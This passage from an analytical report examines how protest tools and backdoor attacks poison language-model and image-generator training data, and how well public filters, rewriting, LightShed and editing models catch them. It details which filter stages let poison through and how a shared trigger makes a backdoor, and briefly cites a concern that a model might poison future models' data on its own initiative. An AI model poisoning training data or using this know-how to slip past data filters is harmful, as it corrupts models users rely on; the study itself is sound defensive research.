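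The losses multiply for protest material too, so a single factor near zero can keep almost all of it out of training data. Graf and colleagues found this with automated web advertisements, whose content doesn't appear in the plain text that crawlers extract. The protest site that assembled its text in the visitor's browser failed in much the same way. Nobody has measured any of these factors for cloaked pictures on the open web.

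Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the effect of nonsense strings but preserved about two-thirds of the misleading claims. Rewriting would therefore probably remove Nepenthes babble, but some of Poison Fountain's false statements might survive.

### From a kept document to a changed model

Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted comments change a model once they are in its training data. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that contained small amounts of biased material, such as answers that favoured Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. The models gave higher probability to sentences that favoured the chosen company, including sentences that were not in the training data.

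Ordinary further training weakened the effect. After the models were trained to act as assistants, the smallest kept about 40% of the bias and a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. A document that gets through every filter can therefore still lose most of its influence before the public uses the model.

The training text also repeated the same few claims many times. For each pair of companies, the team used 40 short texts, all favouring the same side. At the lowest of their three rates, the biased material made up 0.001% of the training text, or roughly 520,000 tokens for the largest model, which was trained on about 52 billion. If each text was about 50 tokens long, that amounts to some 10,000 copies, or about 260 of each text. By contrast, nearly all the Poison Fountain responses that Zhang and colleagues collected were unique, so a model is unlikely to be trained on the same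 text hundreds of times.

### Why 564 protest documents are not 250 backdoor documents

The 564 documents in Common Crawl are more than twice the 250 that created a backdoor in an experiment on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Their tiny share of the crawl is not reassuring by itself, because the experiment found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data.

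But the 250 documents were in the training set, while the 564 were in a raw archive. If filters kept 3% of the 495 Nepenthes pages, about 15 would remain. For comments, at the 0.13% inclusion rate in HalfLife, getting 250 planted comments into the training data would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider the attack feasible because they think automated posting could reach that many pages.

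Even if 564 protest documents survived every filter, they would not create a backdoor, because they share no trigger. In the backdoor experiment, every poisoned document contained the same phrase followed by gibberish, so training on each one slightly strengthened the model's association between the two.

A Nepenthes page and a false programming note push the model in unrelated directions. If each document moves the model one unit, 250 documents pushing the same way move it 250 units. If 564 documents push in random directions, most of the movement cancels out, and the model typically moves about 24 units, the square root of 564. Real training is more complicated, but this cancellation is the main reason the counts can't be compared.

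Clean data also weakens the effect of protest documents, as it does with Nightshade's images, but it hardly weakens a backdoor with a rare trigger. For example, a model trained on a false statement about a popular programming language also trains on thousands of pages that describe the language correctly.

Protest documents from the same tool can still resemble each other. Nepenthes pages generated from the same sample text share vocabulary and many word sequences, so a model might learn to continue that kind of babble. This would matter mainly when a user's prompt already looked like babble.

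Poison Fountain could become coordinated more easily, because its developer, or someone who had taken over the feed, could put a shared trigger into the output. The number of captured documents would then matter. So far 14 are known, and only four of them are text.

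## Do text and code filters remove protest material?

Public filters remove most tarpit pages but pass nearly all of Poison Fountain's code. These filters measure a document's form, so whether its content is true has little effect on either result.

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt four public curation pipelines from published components and ran the tools' output through them. FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline (DCLM) produce text datasets, and StarCoder2's pipeline handles source code. The team also ran ordinary web pages, genuine software manuals and real code through the same filters, and this comparison proved very important for interpreting the results.

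### One page's route through a pipeline

Suppose a small website relays a Poison Fountain note that recommends a command for Python 3.20, a version that doesn't exist. Common Crawl stores the page, and a developer processes it roughly the way FineWeb's builders would.

FineWeb's pipeline first checks each page's address against a list of unwanted sites, which probably doesn't include a small hobby site. Text extraction then uses the page's structure to separate the main text from menus, adverts and footers. Poison Fountain serves plain text, so all of it gets through. For a tarpit such as Iocaine, the amount of text kept depends on the extractor. FineWeb's extracts no main text from nearly all of Iocaine's pages, while DCLM's keeps the text of the links, a median of 1,050 characters per page, and C4's keeps the full page, a median of 1,277 characters.

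The next filter, language identification, uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that a text is in a given language. Dolma 3, the open training set whose filters Graf and colleagues tested, keeps a page only if the estimate for English is above 0.65. The Python note and Nepenthes babble both pass easily. Under DCLM, 99.6% of the babble counts as English, compared with 24.3% of raw crawl pages. Iocaine produces strings of words, and 93.9% of its pages fail.

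Rule-based quality checks measure simple properties of a page, such as its length, word length, proportion of symbols and number of repeated lines. Under the widely used Gopher rules, named after an earlier language model, 98.3% of real web text passes, compared with 36.3% of Iocaine's output. Almost all of Nepenthes's output passes, because its Markov generator copies the word frequencies of the real prose in its sample. The Python note might fail, since technical writing contains many numbers and symbols.

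A learned quality classifier scores each page by how closely it resembles pages its developers consider good, rather than by counting features of the text. They train it on examples of such pages, which often look like Wikipedia or seem educational. DCLM discards pages that score below a threshold. FineWeb does not filter with a quality classifier, but a stricter edition called FineWeb-Edu does.

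Duplicate removal compares pages with each other. The software breaks each page into short overlapping sequences of words and estimates

similarity = sequences found in both pages ÷ sequences found in either page

If two pages contain 1,000 different sequences between them and share 800, their similarity is 0.8. Nobody can compare every pair among billions of pages directly, so the pipeline uses MinHash to reduce each page to a short fingerprint and estimates the overlap from the fingerprints. It then keeps one page from each group of near-copies. This stage removes most of Common Crawl's captures of the self-built tarpit, which recycles its pages, but few captures of Nepenthes or Poison Fountain.

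Nowhere along this route does any software check whether Python 3.20 exists.

### Survival rates and what to compare them with

The table shows the share of each kind of text that each pipeline kept, according to Zhang and colleagues. The last three rows are ordinary material for comparison.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating old books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
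| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

FineWeb's filters remove 87% of Poison Fountain's text (top row), but they also remove 99.7% of the genuine documentation that the team took from seven open-source projects and matched to that text by length. The 87% is therefore not evidence that the filters detect planted errors.

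One Gopher rule accounts for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain text removed. The rule is meant to remove pages with too many numbers and symbols in place of words, and it removes real manuals at an even higher rate. Only 1.6% of Poison Fountain texts written as documentation pass FineWeb's filters, so most of the texts that pass must be in other styles, such as news.

It is also normal for a pipeline to discard most of its input. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), filters modelled on RefinedWeb, another public dataset, kept 13% of the data. The raw crawl sample used by Zhang and colleagues, 1,904 pages from 1,865 hosts, lost a similar share, in large part because only 28.1% of the pages were in English.

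Poison Fountain's text is in English, so English pages are a fairer comparison than the web as a whole. Of the raw pages that passed language identification, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. Poison Fountain's 13.0% survival rate under FineWeb is higher than the rate for the whole web but less than half the rate for English pages. Under C4, its text survives slightly more often than English pages do.

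Too few documents pass the DCLM filter to rank the materials by pass rate. Poison Fountain's 0.1% is one document out of 968, and the raw crawl's 0.2% is about four pages. DCLM also rejects nearly everything in FineWeb, so its low pass rates are little evidence that it singles out protest material.

Most of these rates come from output that the team generated or collected itself. Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had stored survived at similar rates, with 3.0% passing FineWeb's filters, 6.1% passing C4's and 5.9% passing DCLM's.

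A filter that drops a page for the wrong reason still keeps it out of the training data, so these removals protect a model. But the protection is fragile, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about software has good reason to relax a rule that removes manuals, and doing so would also let in Poison Fountain's text.

### Do the surviving documents contain fewer errors?

If a filter detected errors, the documents it kept would have a lower defect rate than the documents it was given. A hand audit of Poison Fountain's output found defects in about two-thirds of the documents, which makes this comparison possible.

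FineWeb's filters kept 27 of the 158 audited texts. Of those 27, 23 (85.2%) were defective, compared with 69.6% before filtering. The sample is so small that the increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that filtering reduced the share of defective texts.

The result is clearer for code, where StarCoder2's pipeline kept Poison Fountain's files at about the same rate as ordinary ones. The pipeline removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, markup, and files with overly long lines or too few letters and digits. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% for 2,000 raw files from 104 GitHub repositories and 95.3% for The Stack, an existing collection of source code. The 1.4-point gap between Poison Fountain and GitHub is small enough to be chance. Of the audited files, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% after.

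At those rates, if somebody uploaded 1,000 Poison Fountain files to public repositories, about 936 would pass the filters, and about 610 of those would contain a defect. All ten Poison Fountain code documents found in Common Crawl also passed, although they were web captures that StarCoder2 would not normally collect.

Judging by Poison Fountain's code, checking whether the libraries and commands in a file exist would do little to improve the filters. Only 3.0% of Poison Fountain's files had an import that the software could not resolve, compared with 10.0% in The Stack. Among Python files that use the standard library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's and 3.8% of the real ones referred to a name that isn't in it. Most of the damage is in the logic, which can be wrong even when every command is real.

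### High scores for bad text

Learned classifiers did worse than counting rules at filtering out this material. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain text an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 it gave to documents from FineWeb. The classifier rates educational value, and false manuals are written in the same style as real ones.

DCLM's classifier produced a wider gap. When the team applied it directly, without the earlier stages, 42.6% of Poison Fountain text scored above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. It also passed 89.7% of Iocaine's output, which has no grammatical articles ("a", "an" or "the"). Classifiers of this type mostly add up evidence from individual words and short phrases, which may be why a string of suitable words can score well without forming a sentence.

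In the full DCLM pipeline, language identification and the Gopher rules remove all of Iocaine's pages before they reach the classifier. A developer who dropped these crude early stages and relied on the classifier alone would keep Poison Fountain text almost four times as often as ordinary English pages.

A perplexity filter works well on Nepenthes, passing only about 1% of its output after text extraction, but the published pipelines don't include one. It would be no use against Poison Fountain, because by this measure the false text looks more normal than real web pages, with a median perplexity of 31 compared with 42 for FineWeb.

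Graf and colleagues planted a comment in a stored web page. The comment said that gravity does not exist in Australia and that this explains why people there do "crazy stunts". Dolma 3's quality filter gave the page a score nearly 300 times the threshold for its topic. Its classifier scores each page as a whole, so one absurd comment hardly affects the score if the rest of the page is good.

For the same reason, polishing a planted comment does little to help it survive filtering. The team had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, with feedback from the filters after each one, and survival did not rise significantly. For a tarpit, which fills the whole page, layout can determine whether it gets through the filters.

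### The same babble in a different layout

Like Nepenthes, the self-built tarpit on a blog uses a Markov generator, but Zhang and colleagues found that 69.1% of its archived pages survived FineWeb's filters and 63.6% survived C4's. The pages passed all the counting rules, and only duplicate removal and DCLM's classifier rejected any of them.

To find out why, the team copied the blog's page layout, filled it with babble generated from 19th-century scientific prose, and changed one feature at a time. FineWeb kept 91.9% of the pages in the original layout. The changes either left that figure the same or lowered it, to as little as 0.0%. The share of pages kept ranged from 7.4% to 49.2% under C4 and from 0.0% to 4.4% under DCLM. Some changes that led FineWeb to remove nearly every page made no difference under C4.

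The choice of source text had less effect on FineWeb, which kept 96.7% of the pages when the babble imitated modern web text. It did affect C4, whose list of blocked words rejected about half of the scientific pages because they discussed sexual selection.

Tarpits have no general survival rate. About one in 16 pages from Nepenthes passes FineWeb's filters, compared with more than two in three from a blogger's homemade tarpit, whose text makes no more sense. A new release could also change a tarpit's layout and make these figures out of date.

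### Rewriting web pages before training

When a language model rewrites web pages, it replaces the original wording and so destroys anything that depends on exact characters, even though the rewriting isn't designed to catch poison.

To test rewriting, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed every filter and planted one of four known kinds of poison in each. They split the text into paragraphs of at most 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. They then rejoined the paragraphs and checked for the poison with either another language model or a text search.

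| Planted material | Pages | What the team looked for | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | The trigger and the characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same harmful answer | 300 | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
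| A claim that one company or product beats another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so it would probably preserve many of Poison Fountain's false statements. Its effect on Nepenthes babble is harder to predict. The crude poison in this test was random characters, which have no meaning to paraphrase, whereas Nepenthes babble consists of real words in roughly grammatical order. A rewriting model might drop the babble, or might turn it into fluent sentences that the original never contained, which would be more likely to pass later filters. The team tested published attacks rather than the output of protest tools, so these predictions are guesses.

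The instructions also matter. The team asked GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, only to paraphrase. A current model told to fix mistakes as it rewrites might remove some of Poison Fountain's errors, but it could also introduce its own.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Private pipelines are harder to assess because companies describe them in a few sentences. OpenAI's fullest description follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which sets out what makers of general-purpose models should publish about their data and calls this a "common minimal baseline".

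OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the training data at more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 billion images. It names Common Crawl as a source of text, alongside pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot. Public datasets go through "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering". OpenAI may also use keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files to remove illegal content. The summary doesn't mention poisoning.

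The summary gives even less detail about how OpenAI treats pictures. OpenAI filters them "to support quality, safety, and multimodal understanding", and it collects captions and alternative text along with crawled images. Nightshade's users are supposed to name the picture's subject in that text. The summary does not mention altered or cloaked pictures. It covers a model that reads images and writes text, so it does not describe how OpenAI filters data for a model that generates images.

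OpenAI's other documents add little. In a privacy guide, OpenAI (2025) says that it excludes websites known for spam, illegal content or harmful material, and then removes duplicates. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality" and mentions safety classifiers and the removal of personal information. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers only to "a variety of techniques". In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI credits part of the model's better alignment to the composition of its pretraining data, so the company evidently selects data for more than quality, but the overview doesn't explain how.

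Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is similarly brief about training data. It mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and says the company conducts due diligence on its data.

Anthropic has been more open about poisoning as a research problem. It took part in the 250-document backdoor experiment, which it called the largest poisoning investigation to date. Its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview also considers the danger of "Poisoning the training data of future models", but there the concern is that the model itself would poison the data on its own initiative, rather than an artist or outside attacker.

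The most direct statement about companies' defences is second-hand. *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, a 2025 Ars Technica article, says that Laxmi Korada of Microsoft reported the previous May that all the leading AI companies had developed countermeasures to poisoning. Korada singled out OpenAI as "quite vigilant" and good at spotting early signs of an attempt, but still considered poisoning a serious threat. The article also reports that OpenAI's crawler was the only major one to have escaped at the time from Nepenthes, a maze that traps crawlers. Escaping limits how many pages a crawler collects from the maze, but the crawler may already have stored some, and whether those reach a model depends on the filters.

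### How well do public pipelines represent private ones?

Public and private pipelines overlap in raw material and general methods. OpenAI uses text from Common Crawl, the archive behind all three public text datasets, and both companies report removing duplicates and using some kind of classifier. Filters of these types probably respond mainly to form, wherever they run.

These percentages don't carry over to private pipelines. One public pipeline kept 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text and another kept 50.8% of the same text, so a private pipeline's rate could plausibly fall anywhere in that range or outside it. The reconstructed pipelines are also approximate, because the rebuilt FineWeb filters kept only 84.8% of documents that were already in FineWeb, although the original filters had accepted all of them.

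Private pipelines can also include steps the public tests left out. OpenAI says it also applies any robots.txt instructions it has for GPTBot to public web datasets. If a site's robots.txt bars GPTBot from a Nepenthes maze, OpenAI should discard pages from that maze even if Common Crawl has stored them. The same would apply to any Poison Fountain pages that a site marks as off limits to GPTBot.

A company with enough computing power could also have a language model check each document for errors. When Zhang and colleagues tried six models on the audited documents, the best two agreed with the human readers 80% of the time, but calling every document defective would have matched them 68% of the time. The companies have not said whether they use stronger models this way.

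Developers might instead decide to filter less. Experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* suggest that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality data. Filtering less would let in more tarpit babble, probably with little harm to the model. It would also let in more of Poison Fountain's text, whose fluent falsehoods could harm even a model that is resilient to low-quality data.

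## Can developers detect and clean poisoned images?

A developer who finds a perturbed picture can delete it or purify it, which means removing the perturbation and keeping the picture. The choice matters to artists because deletion keeps their work out of training, as most of them wanted, while purification lets the company train on it anyway. The standard filters for captioned pictures are poor at finding Nightshade's output, but software built to detect it does much better, at least in the laboratory.

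### What the usual filters do

Suppose an artist alters a painting of a dog so that an image generator's encoder maps it close to images of cats, then posts it with the alt text "a dog on a beach".

A caption-match filter uses a model such as CLIP to score how well each caption describes its image, and drops pairs with low scores. It would remove a poisoned painting of a dog only if CLIP also represented the painting as something other than a dog. Nightshade's perturbation targets a different kind of encoder, so the poisoned pair will often pass the filter.

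An aesthetic filter scores a picture by predicting how attractive people would find it. A perturbation that people can hardly see should barely change the score, although a high intensity setting might leave visible marks that lower it. The filter would probably discard a blurry, harmless snapshot of a dog before a well-painted poisoned image.

Duplicate removal generally won't drop different treated paintings, because they don't resemble each other. It could remove a treated painting if the artist posted the untreated version years ago. The two versions look almost the same, so if the filter keeps the older one, the developer gets a clean copy instead of the poisoned one.

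Replacing web captions with machine-written ones corrects the caption of a cat picture that somebody has labelled "dog", but it doesn't help with the treated painting if the captioning model recognises the dog in it.

Shan and colleagues tested caption matching and replacement captions on Nightshade images. They did not test filtering by aesthetic score or duplicate removal, so any claim about the effects of these two filters is a guess based on how they work.

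### Nightshade's own defence tests

The Nightshade paper assumes that the developer knows how the tool makes poisoned images and has the model it uses to calculate them. It tests several defences against 300 poisoned images per concept, both on a model trained from scratch and on SDXL.

| Defence | Treated pictures caught | Clean pictures wrongly flagged | Drop in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
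| Caption matching | 47% | 10% | Under 4% |
| Removing pairs with unusually high training loss | 47% | 10% | Under 5% |
| Removing pairs with unusual gradients | Under 32% | 10% | Not given |
| Machine-written captions for every picture | Does not apply | Does not apply | Under 6% |

Training loss measures the model's error on a picture-caption pair, and a gradient is the adjustment that the pair would make to the model. Poisoned pairs should have unusual losses and gradients, but so do many harmless pairs, because web data is so varied. The team warns that deleting these harmless pairs would probably hurt the model, because odd examples help it with rare requests.

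Caption matching did catch 89% of crudely mislabelled pictures, at the same 10% false positive rate. Shan and colleagues attribute the gap to what the two kinds of encoder learn. A caption-matching model learns to match text to pictures, so it concentrates on broad content, while an image generator's encoder has to rebuild the picture and so responds more to the fine detail that the perturbation alters.

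Filtering out 47% of the 300 poisoned images still left 159, more than enough for the attack to work. Removing half the poisoned images would help more when a concept had barely enough of them to be affected.

The team also considered watching for a sudden rise in pictures of one concept. They drew pairs of random 500,000-picture samples from LAION's 5 billion pictures. Over 19% of concepts differed in frequency by more than 30% between two samples by chance. Adding 300 poisoned pictures changed the frequency by less than 30% for over 91% of the poisoned concepts, so most attacks would look like ordinary variation.

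Further training on clean data didn't quickly repair the damage either. The team poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 images and then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

These defences would perform worse on real web data. In the caption-matching test, 63% of the flagged pictures were poisoned, but the test's percentages imply that about a quarter of all the tested pictures were. If only one picture in 1,000 were poisoned, then out of a million pictures the filter would catch 470 poisoned ones and discard 99,900 clean ones, more than 200 for each poisoned one it caught.

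Shan and colleagues, who made Nightshade, concluded that the defences they tested had limited effect. Their detectors all looked for image-caption pairs that were odd in some general way. None learned from examples of Nightshade's output, although the developer in their scenario could have made as many examples as they liked. The researchers thought a caption-matching model customised to respond to Nightshade's perturbations might do better, and left that to future work.

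### LightShed: learning a tool's fingerprint

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to recognise the perturbations that Nightshade adds to pictures. Anyone can download Nightshade and run it on clean pictures to produce training examples, because the difference between each original and its poisoned version is the perturbation.

As Martin and colleagues describe it, LightShed's network learns to ignore what a picture shows and to reproduce only the perturbation. If x̃ is the published picture, the network produces an estimate δ̂ of what the tool added. The software then measures how much pattern the estimate contains, using Shannon entropy:

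H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the estimate's pixels that have the i-th possible value. If every pixel has the same value, H is 0. If four values are equally common, H is 2. A clean picture should produce an almost blank estimate with an entropy near zero, and a treated one should produce something richer. If H is above a set threshold, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the estimate:

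cleaned picture = x̃ − δ̂

LightShed flagged 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and passed 100% of clean ones. LightShed's project page and the University of Cambridge both shorten this to "99.98% accuracy". The figures apply only to Nightshade, whose output the researchers could generate freely for training. The perfect result on clean pictures also doesn't rule out false positives. If a test included 10,000 clean pictures and flagged none, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

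Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed generalises across perturbation techniques, so a single model can recognise the output of different tools. According to Martin and colleagues, it also reconstructs perturbations well when an artist has combined tools or moderately processed the image afterwards. But the 99.98% figure applies only to Nightshade, and a later study found that LightShed was not the best available method against Mist, a tool similar to Glaze. When a new protection tool appears, a developer can download it and retrain the detector, which would be harder if the tool were kept private.

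The LightShed team shares its code only on request and only for research, but a large company could build its own version from the published method.

### Why the perturbations are recognisable

Martin and colleagues found that Glaze and Nightshade perturbations have low entropy, meaning they are fairly predictable. Unlike random static, they also follow the content of the picture.

One of their tests broke each picture down into wave patterns of different scales and directions. A photograph of a picket fence, for instance, has one dominant direction because its slats repeat from side to side. The two tools added most of their changes along the directions that already dominated the picture, whereas noise would add a little to every direction and scale. This helps hide the changes from people, but it is also a regularity that a detector can learn.

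The regularity probably arises because the software runs the same kind of search against the same encoder for every picture. Hanna Foerster, the first author of LightShed, told Fast Company Middle East (*Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*) that the perturbation varies between pictures but "it's still the same process that is applied."

When Martin and colleagues applied Glaze and Nightshade one after the other, the detectable structure became stronger, which makes the images easier to detect. The University of Chicago's download page advises artists who want both kinds of protection to run Nightshade first and Glaze second, so the most careful artists may publish the images that are easiest to detect.

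Toolmakers could try to make the perturbations less regular, but according to Fast Company Middle East, blocking LightShed would take far more randomness, which might spoil the picture for human viewers. Foerster said her team had considered stronger designs but couldn't guarantee that nobody would find another way to break them.

### Simple preprocessing in 2024

Removing a perturbation doesn't require a detector trained on the tool that added it. Hönig, Rando and colleagues showed this for style mimicry in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024). They used ordinary image-processing software, most of which predated the protections.

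The researchers tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, a tool designed to stop people from making fake pictures of a particular person. They protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, then preprocessed the protected pictures and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. Crowd workers compared each imitation with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. They would prefer the imitation based on protected work 50% of the time if protection no longer made any difference, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

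The best of the four removal methods reached a median above 40% against each of the three tools. It did about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), which answered an objection the Glaze team had raised against an earlier removal method. But results varied a lot between artists, and an artist cannot check in advance how well a tool will protect their work.

Glaze did poorly even when Hönig and colleagues made no attempt to remove it. Raters preferred the imitation made from protected pictures 30% of the time, while the original Glaze results implied 10% at most. The researchers attribute the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning software. This is a serious weakness, because an artist can't choose which software a copyist will use.

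The raters were crowd workers, and artists might have noticed faults that they missed. Hönig and colleagues approached artists, but most were reluctant to help expose the limits of tools they relied on. The study also didn't include Nightshade.

The same methods also worked on Glaze 2.0, which came out after the main study. The toolmakers then released version 2.1 to resist them. By September, *GLEAN* (2024) had reported promising results for a removal method trained on pictures protected with Glaze 2.1.

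### General editing models in 2026

By February 2026, people copying protected images no longer needed special software to remove the protection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested general image-editing models that follow written instructions, including the one in ChatGPT and several free ones. In eight case studies covering six protection schemes, these models removed the protection without being adapted to the scheme.

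Four of the case studies compared the editing models with software designed to remove a specific protection, and the editing models did better each time. In the test on Mist, they outperformed LightShed. People who viewed the cleaned Mist pictures judged that they were high quality and had kept the style, so they would still be useful to a copyist for training.

More capable editing models removed protections more thoroughly, so the perturbation in an already published picture will probably become easier to remove each year. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to design protections that would withstand their own method by building the editing model into two existing schemes, but the model still removed the perturbations. A watermark that hides its signal in an image's coarse patterns looked more promising, but a much simpler alteration destroyed it.

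How far this applies to Nightshade is less certain, because the case studies covered fake faces, watermarks, the tracing of misused pictures and style mimicry, but not the poisoning of a general-purpose model. The results for the first four also come from the best of eight pairs of instructions, which somewhat overstates how well the method works. I expect an editing model to weaken Nightshade's perturbations, since they are similar in kind to Mist's. A proper test would train an image generator on the cleaned pictures and check whether "dog" still produced dogs.

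### The toolmakers' reply

In its introduction to Glaze, the University of Chicago team warns that the tool is "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry", because a future method could defeat the protection already applied to artists' pictures.

In a published reply to Hönig and colleagues, the University of Chicago team confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. Their main technical objection was that the method removes some of the artist's own detail along with the perturbation, because it replaces many of the picture's pixels with a model's predictions. The damage was worst in faces, textured art and high-contrast art. The team later added that the attackers' own code produced better pictures than the version they had first tested, which weakens the objection.

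Cleaning does less damage to art with flat colours and little texture, such as cartoons and anime, so the protection is easier to remove. Glaze's changes are also more visible on this kind of art.

The two teams disagree most about whether a tool that can be broken is still worth using. Hönig and colleagues fear that a false sense of security will lead artists to publish work they would otherwise have held back. The Chicago team compares Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways past them. It expects artists to update the tool and reapply it to their pictures.

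The comparison with spam filters is imperfect because updating Glaze does nothing for copies that somebody has already downloaded, whereas an updated spam filter protects every message that arrives afterwards. The pictures that scrapers took from Cara will keep whatever protection they had at the time.

Shan and colleagues argue for Nightshade as a deterrent, pointing out that a potent poison can work even if crawlers collect only a small part of it. They also imagine content owners coordinating. For example, Disney might poison "Cinderella" by itself and agree with other studios on how to poison "mermaid".

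Neither Glaze nor Nightshade appears to have been updated to counter LightShed, although the LightShed researchers say they warned the toolmakers. The University of Chicago's announcement of Glaze 2.2 mentions only support for newer Nvidia graphics cards. The latest Nightshade release listed, 1.0.2, fixed a bug on Macs in April 2024, more than a year before LightShed. As long as Nightshade stays the same, a company can train a detector once and keep using it.

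### From the laboratory to billions of pictures

Shan and colleagues note that any filter has to work on billions of pictures. No one has published a test of LightShed or an editing model on a collection that large, and the companies don't mention cloaked pictures in their public summaries. Pleimling and colleagues couldn't afford to run the commercial editing model on all their test pictures, so for some case studies they used it only on those that were hardest for the free models.

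A rough calculation suggests that detecting poisoned images would be cheap but cleaning every image would be expensive. It uses a price of $4 per processor-hour, based on the estimated cost of training the first Stable Diffusion. The speeds below are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the costs.

| Task | Assumed speed per processor | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 5 billion pictures with a detector | 1,000 pictures a second | 1,400 | $5,600 |
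| Clean all 5 billion with an editing model | 1 picture a second | 1.4 million | $5.6 million |
| Clean only 88 million flagged pictures | 1 picture a second | 24,000 | $98,000 |

The figure of 88 million in the last row is based on ten published pictures for every download of Glaze or Nightshade, which is probably too many. Cleaning the whole collection would take about nine times as much computing as training the first Stable Diffusion. It would also alter billions of harmless pictures, so a developer has good reason to run a detector first.

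False positives would hardly matter if a detector worked as well as LightShed did in the laboratory. If it wrongly flagged one clean picture in 10,000, a developer with 5 billion clean pictures would lose 500,000. With the caption-matching filter, which wrongly flags 10%, the developer would lose 500 million.

Missed pictures are a bigger uncertainty. Even if all 88 million were treated with Nightshade, a detector that caught 99.98% would leave only 17,600 spread over thousands of concepts, too few to affect most of them. But websites shrink, crop and compress pictures, and artists use different settings and versions. If this cut detection to 90%, 8.8 million treated pictures would remain, an average of hundreds per concept, which could be enough to corrupt some of the rarer ones.

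These costs also affect the deterrence argument. Licensing 88 million pictures at one cent each would cost $880,000, about nine times the assumed cost of cleaning them. A company would also have to pay engineers to build and maintain the cleaning system, which a small developer might find harder than paying for the computing. For a large developer, Nightshade in its present form adds little to the cost of using pictures without permission.

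## Does filtering for protest material also catch malicious backdoors?

If artists and site owners keep feeding bad data to crawlers in protest, developers have a reason to build stronger filters, which might also stop attackers who plant backdoors. Developers disclose too little about their filters for outsiders to know whether protest has changed them. Researchers can more easily test whether a filter that removes protest material also removes backdoors. The results depend on the kind of filter, and most of the encouraging ones come from small image datasets.

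### The same document with and without poison

Zhang and colleagues ran poisoned documents from three published backdoor attacks through the filters they had used on the protest tools' output. One attack puts a rare word into movie reviews, so that a model trained to classify reviews gives the attacker's answer whenever the word appears. TrojanPuzzle targets models that complete code. SUDO alters the example answers that teach a chatbot how to respond, so that a trigger makes it comply with harmful requests.

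The team paired each poisoned document with its clean original. The published movie reviews were the output of a defence that had deleted the trigger words, so the team first put those words back. The table shows the percentage of poisoned documents that passed the filters minus the percentage of clean ones that did, in percentage points. A negative number means the filters removed more poisoned documents than clean ones.

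| Attack | Pairs | Individual filters in sequence | Full pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 445 | −3.4 | 0.0 |
| TrojanPuzzle | 180 | 0.0 | −3.3 to 0.0 |
| SUDO | 2,000 | +4.6 | −5.9 to +6.4 |

No difference is larger than 6.4 points, and the largest one favours the attacker.

These small numbers are informative because each poisoned document is paired with its original. A survival rate is hard to interpret on its own, since a filter that drops 60% of poisoned reviews may also drop 60% of clean ones. The genuine manuals that the team compared with Poison Fountain's text matched it only in length and genre, but paired documents share a subject, a style and a source, so any difference in survival comes from the attacker's changes. The figures are net differences, though, so if a filter dropped ten poisoned reviews whose originals it kept, and kept ten others whose originals it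 dropped, the difference would be zero.

The 3.4-point loss for the movie reviews came entirely from the perplexity filter, which the published pipelines omit. The same filter removes about 99% of Nepenthes babble. This is the test's best evidence that filtering for protest material also catches malicious backdoors, because a developer who added the filter to remove tarpit text would also catch some poisoned reviews. But it would catch only about 15 more of the 445 reviews.

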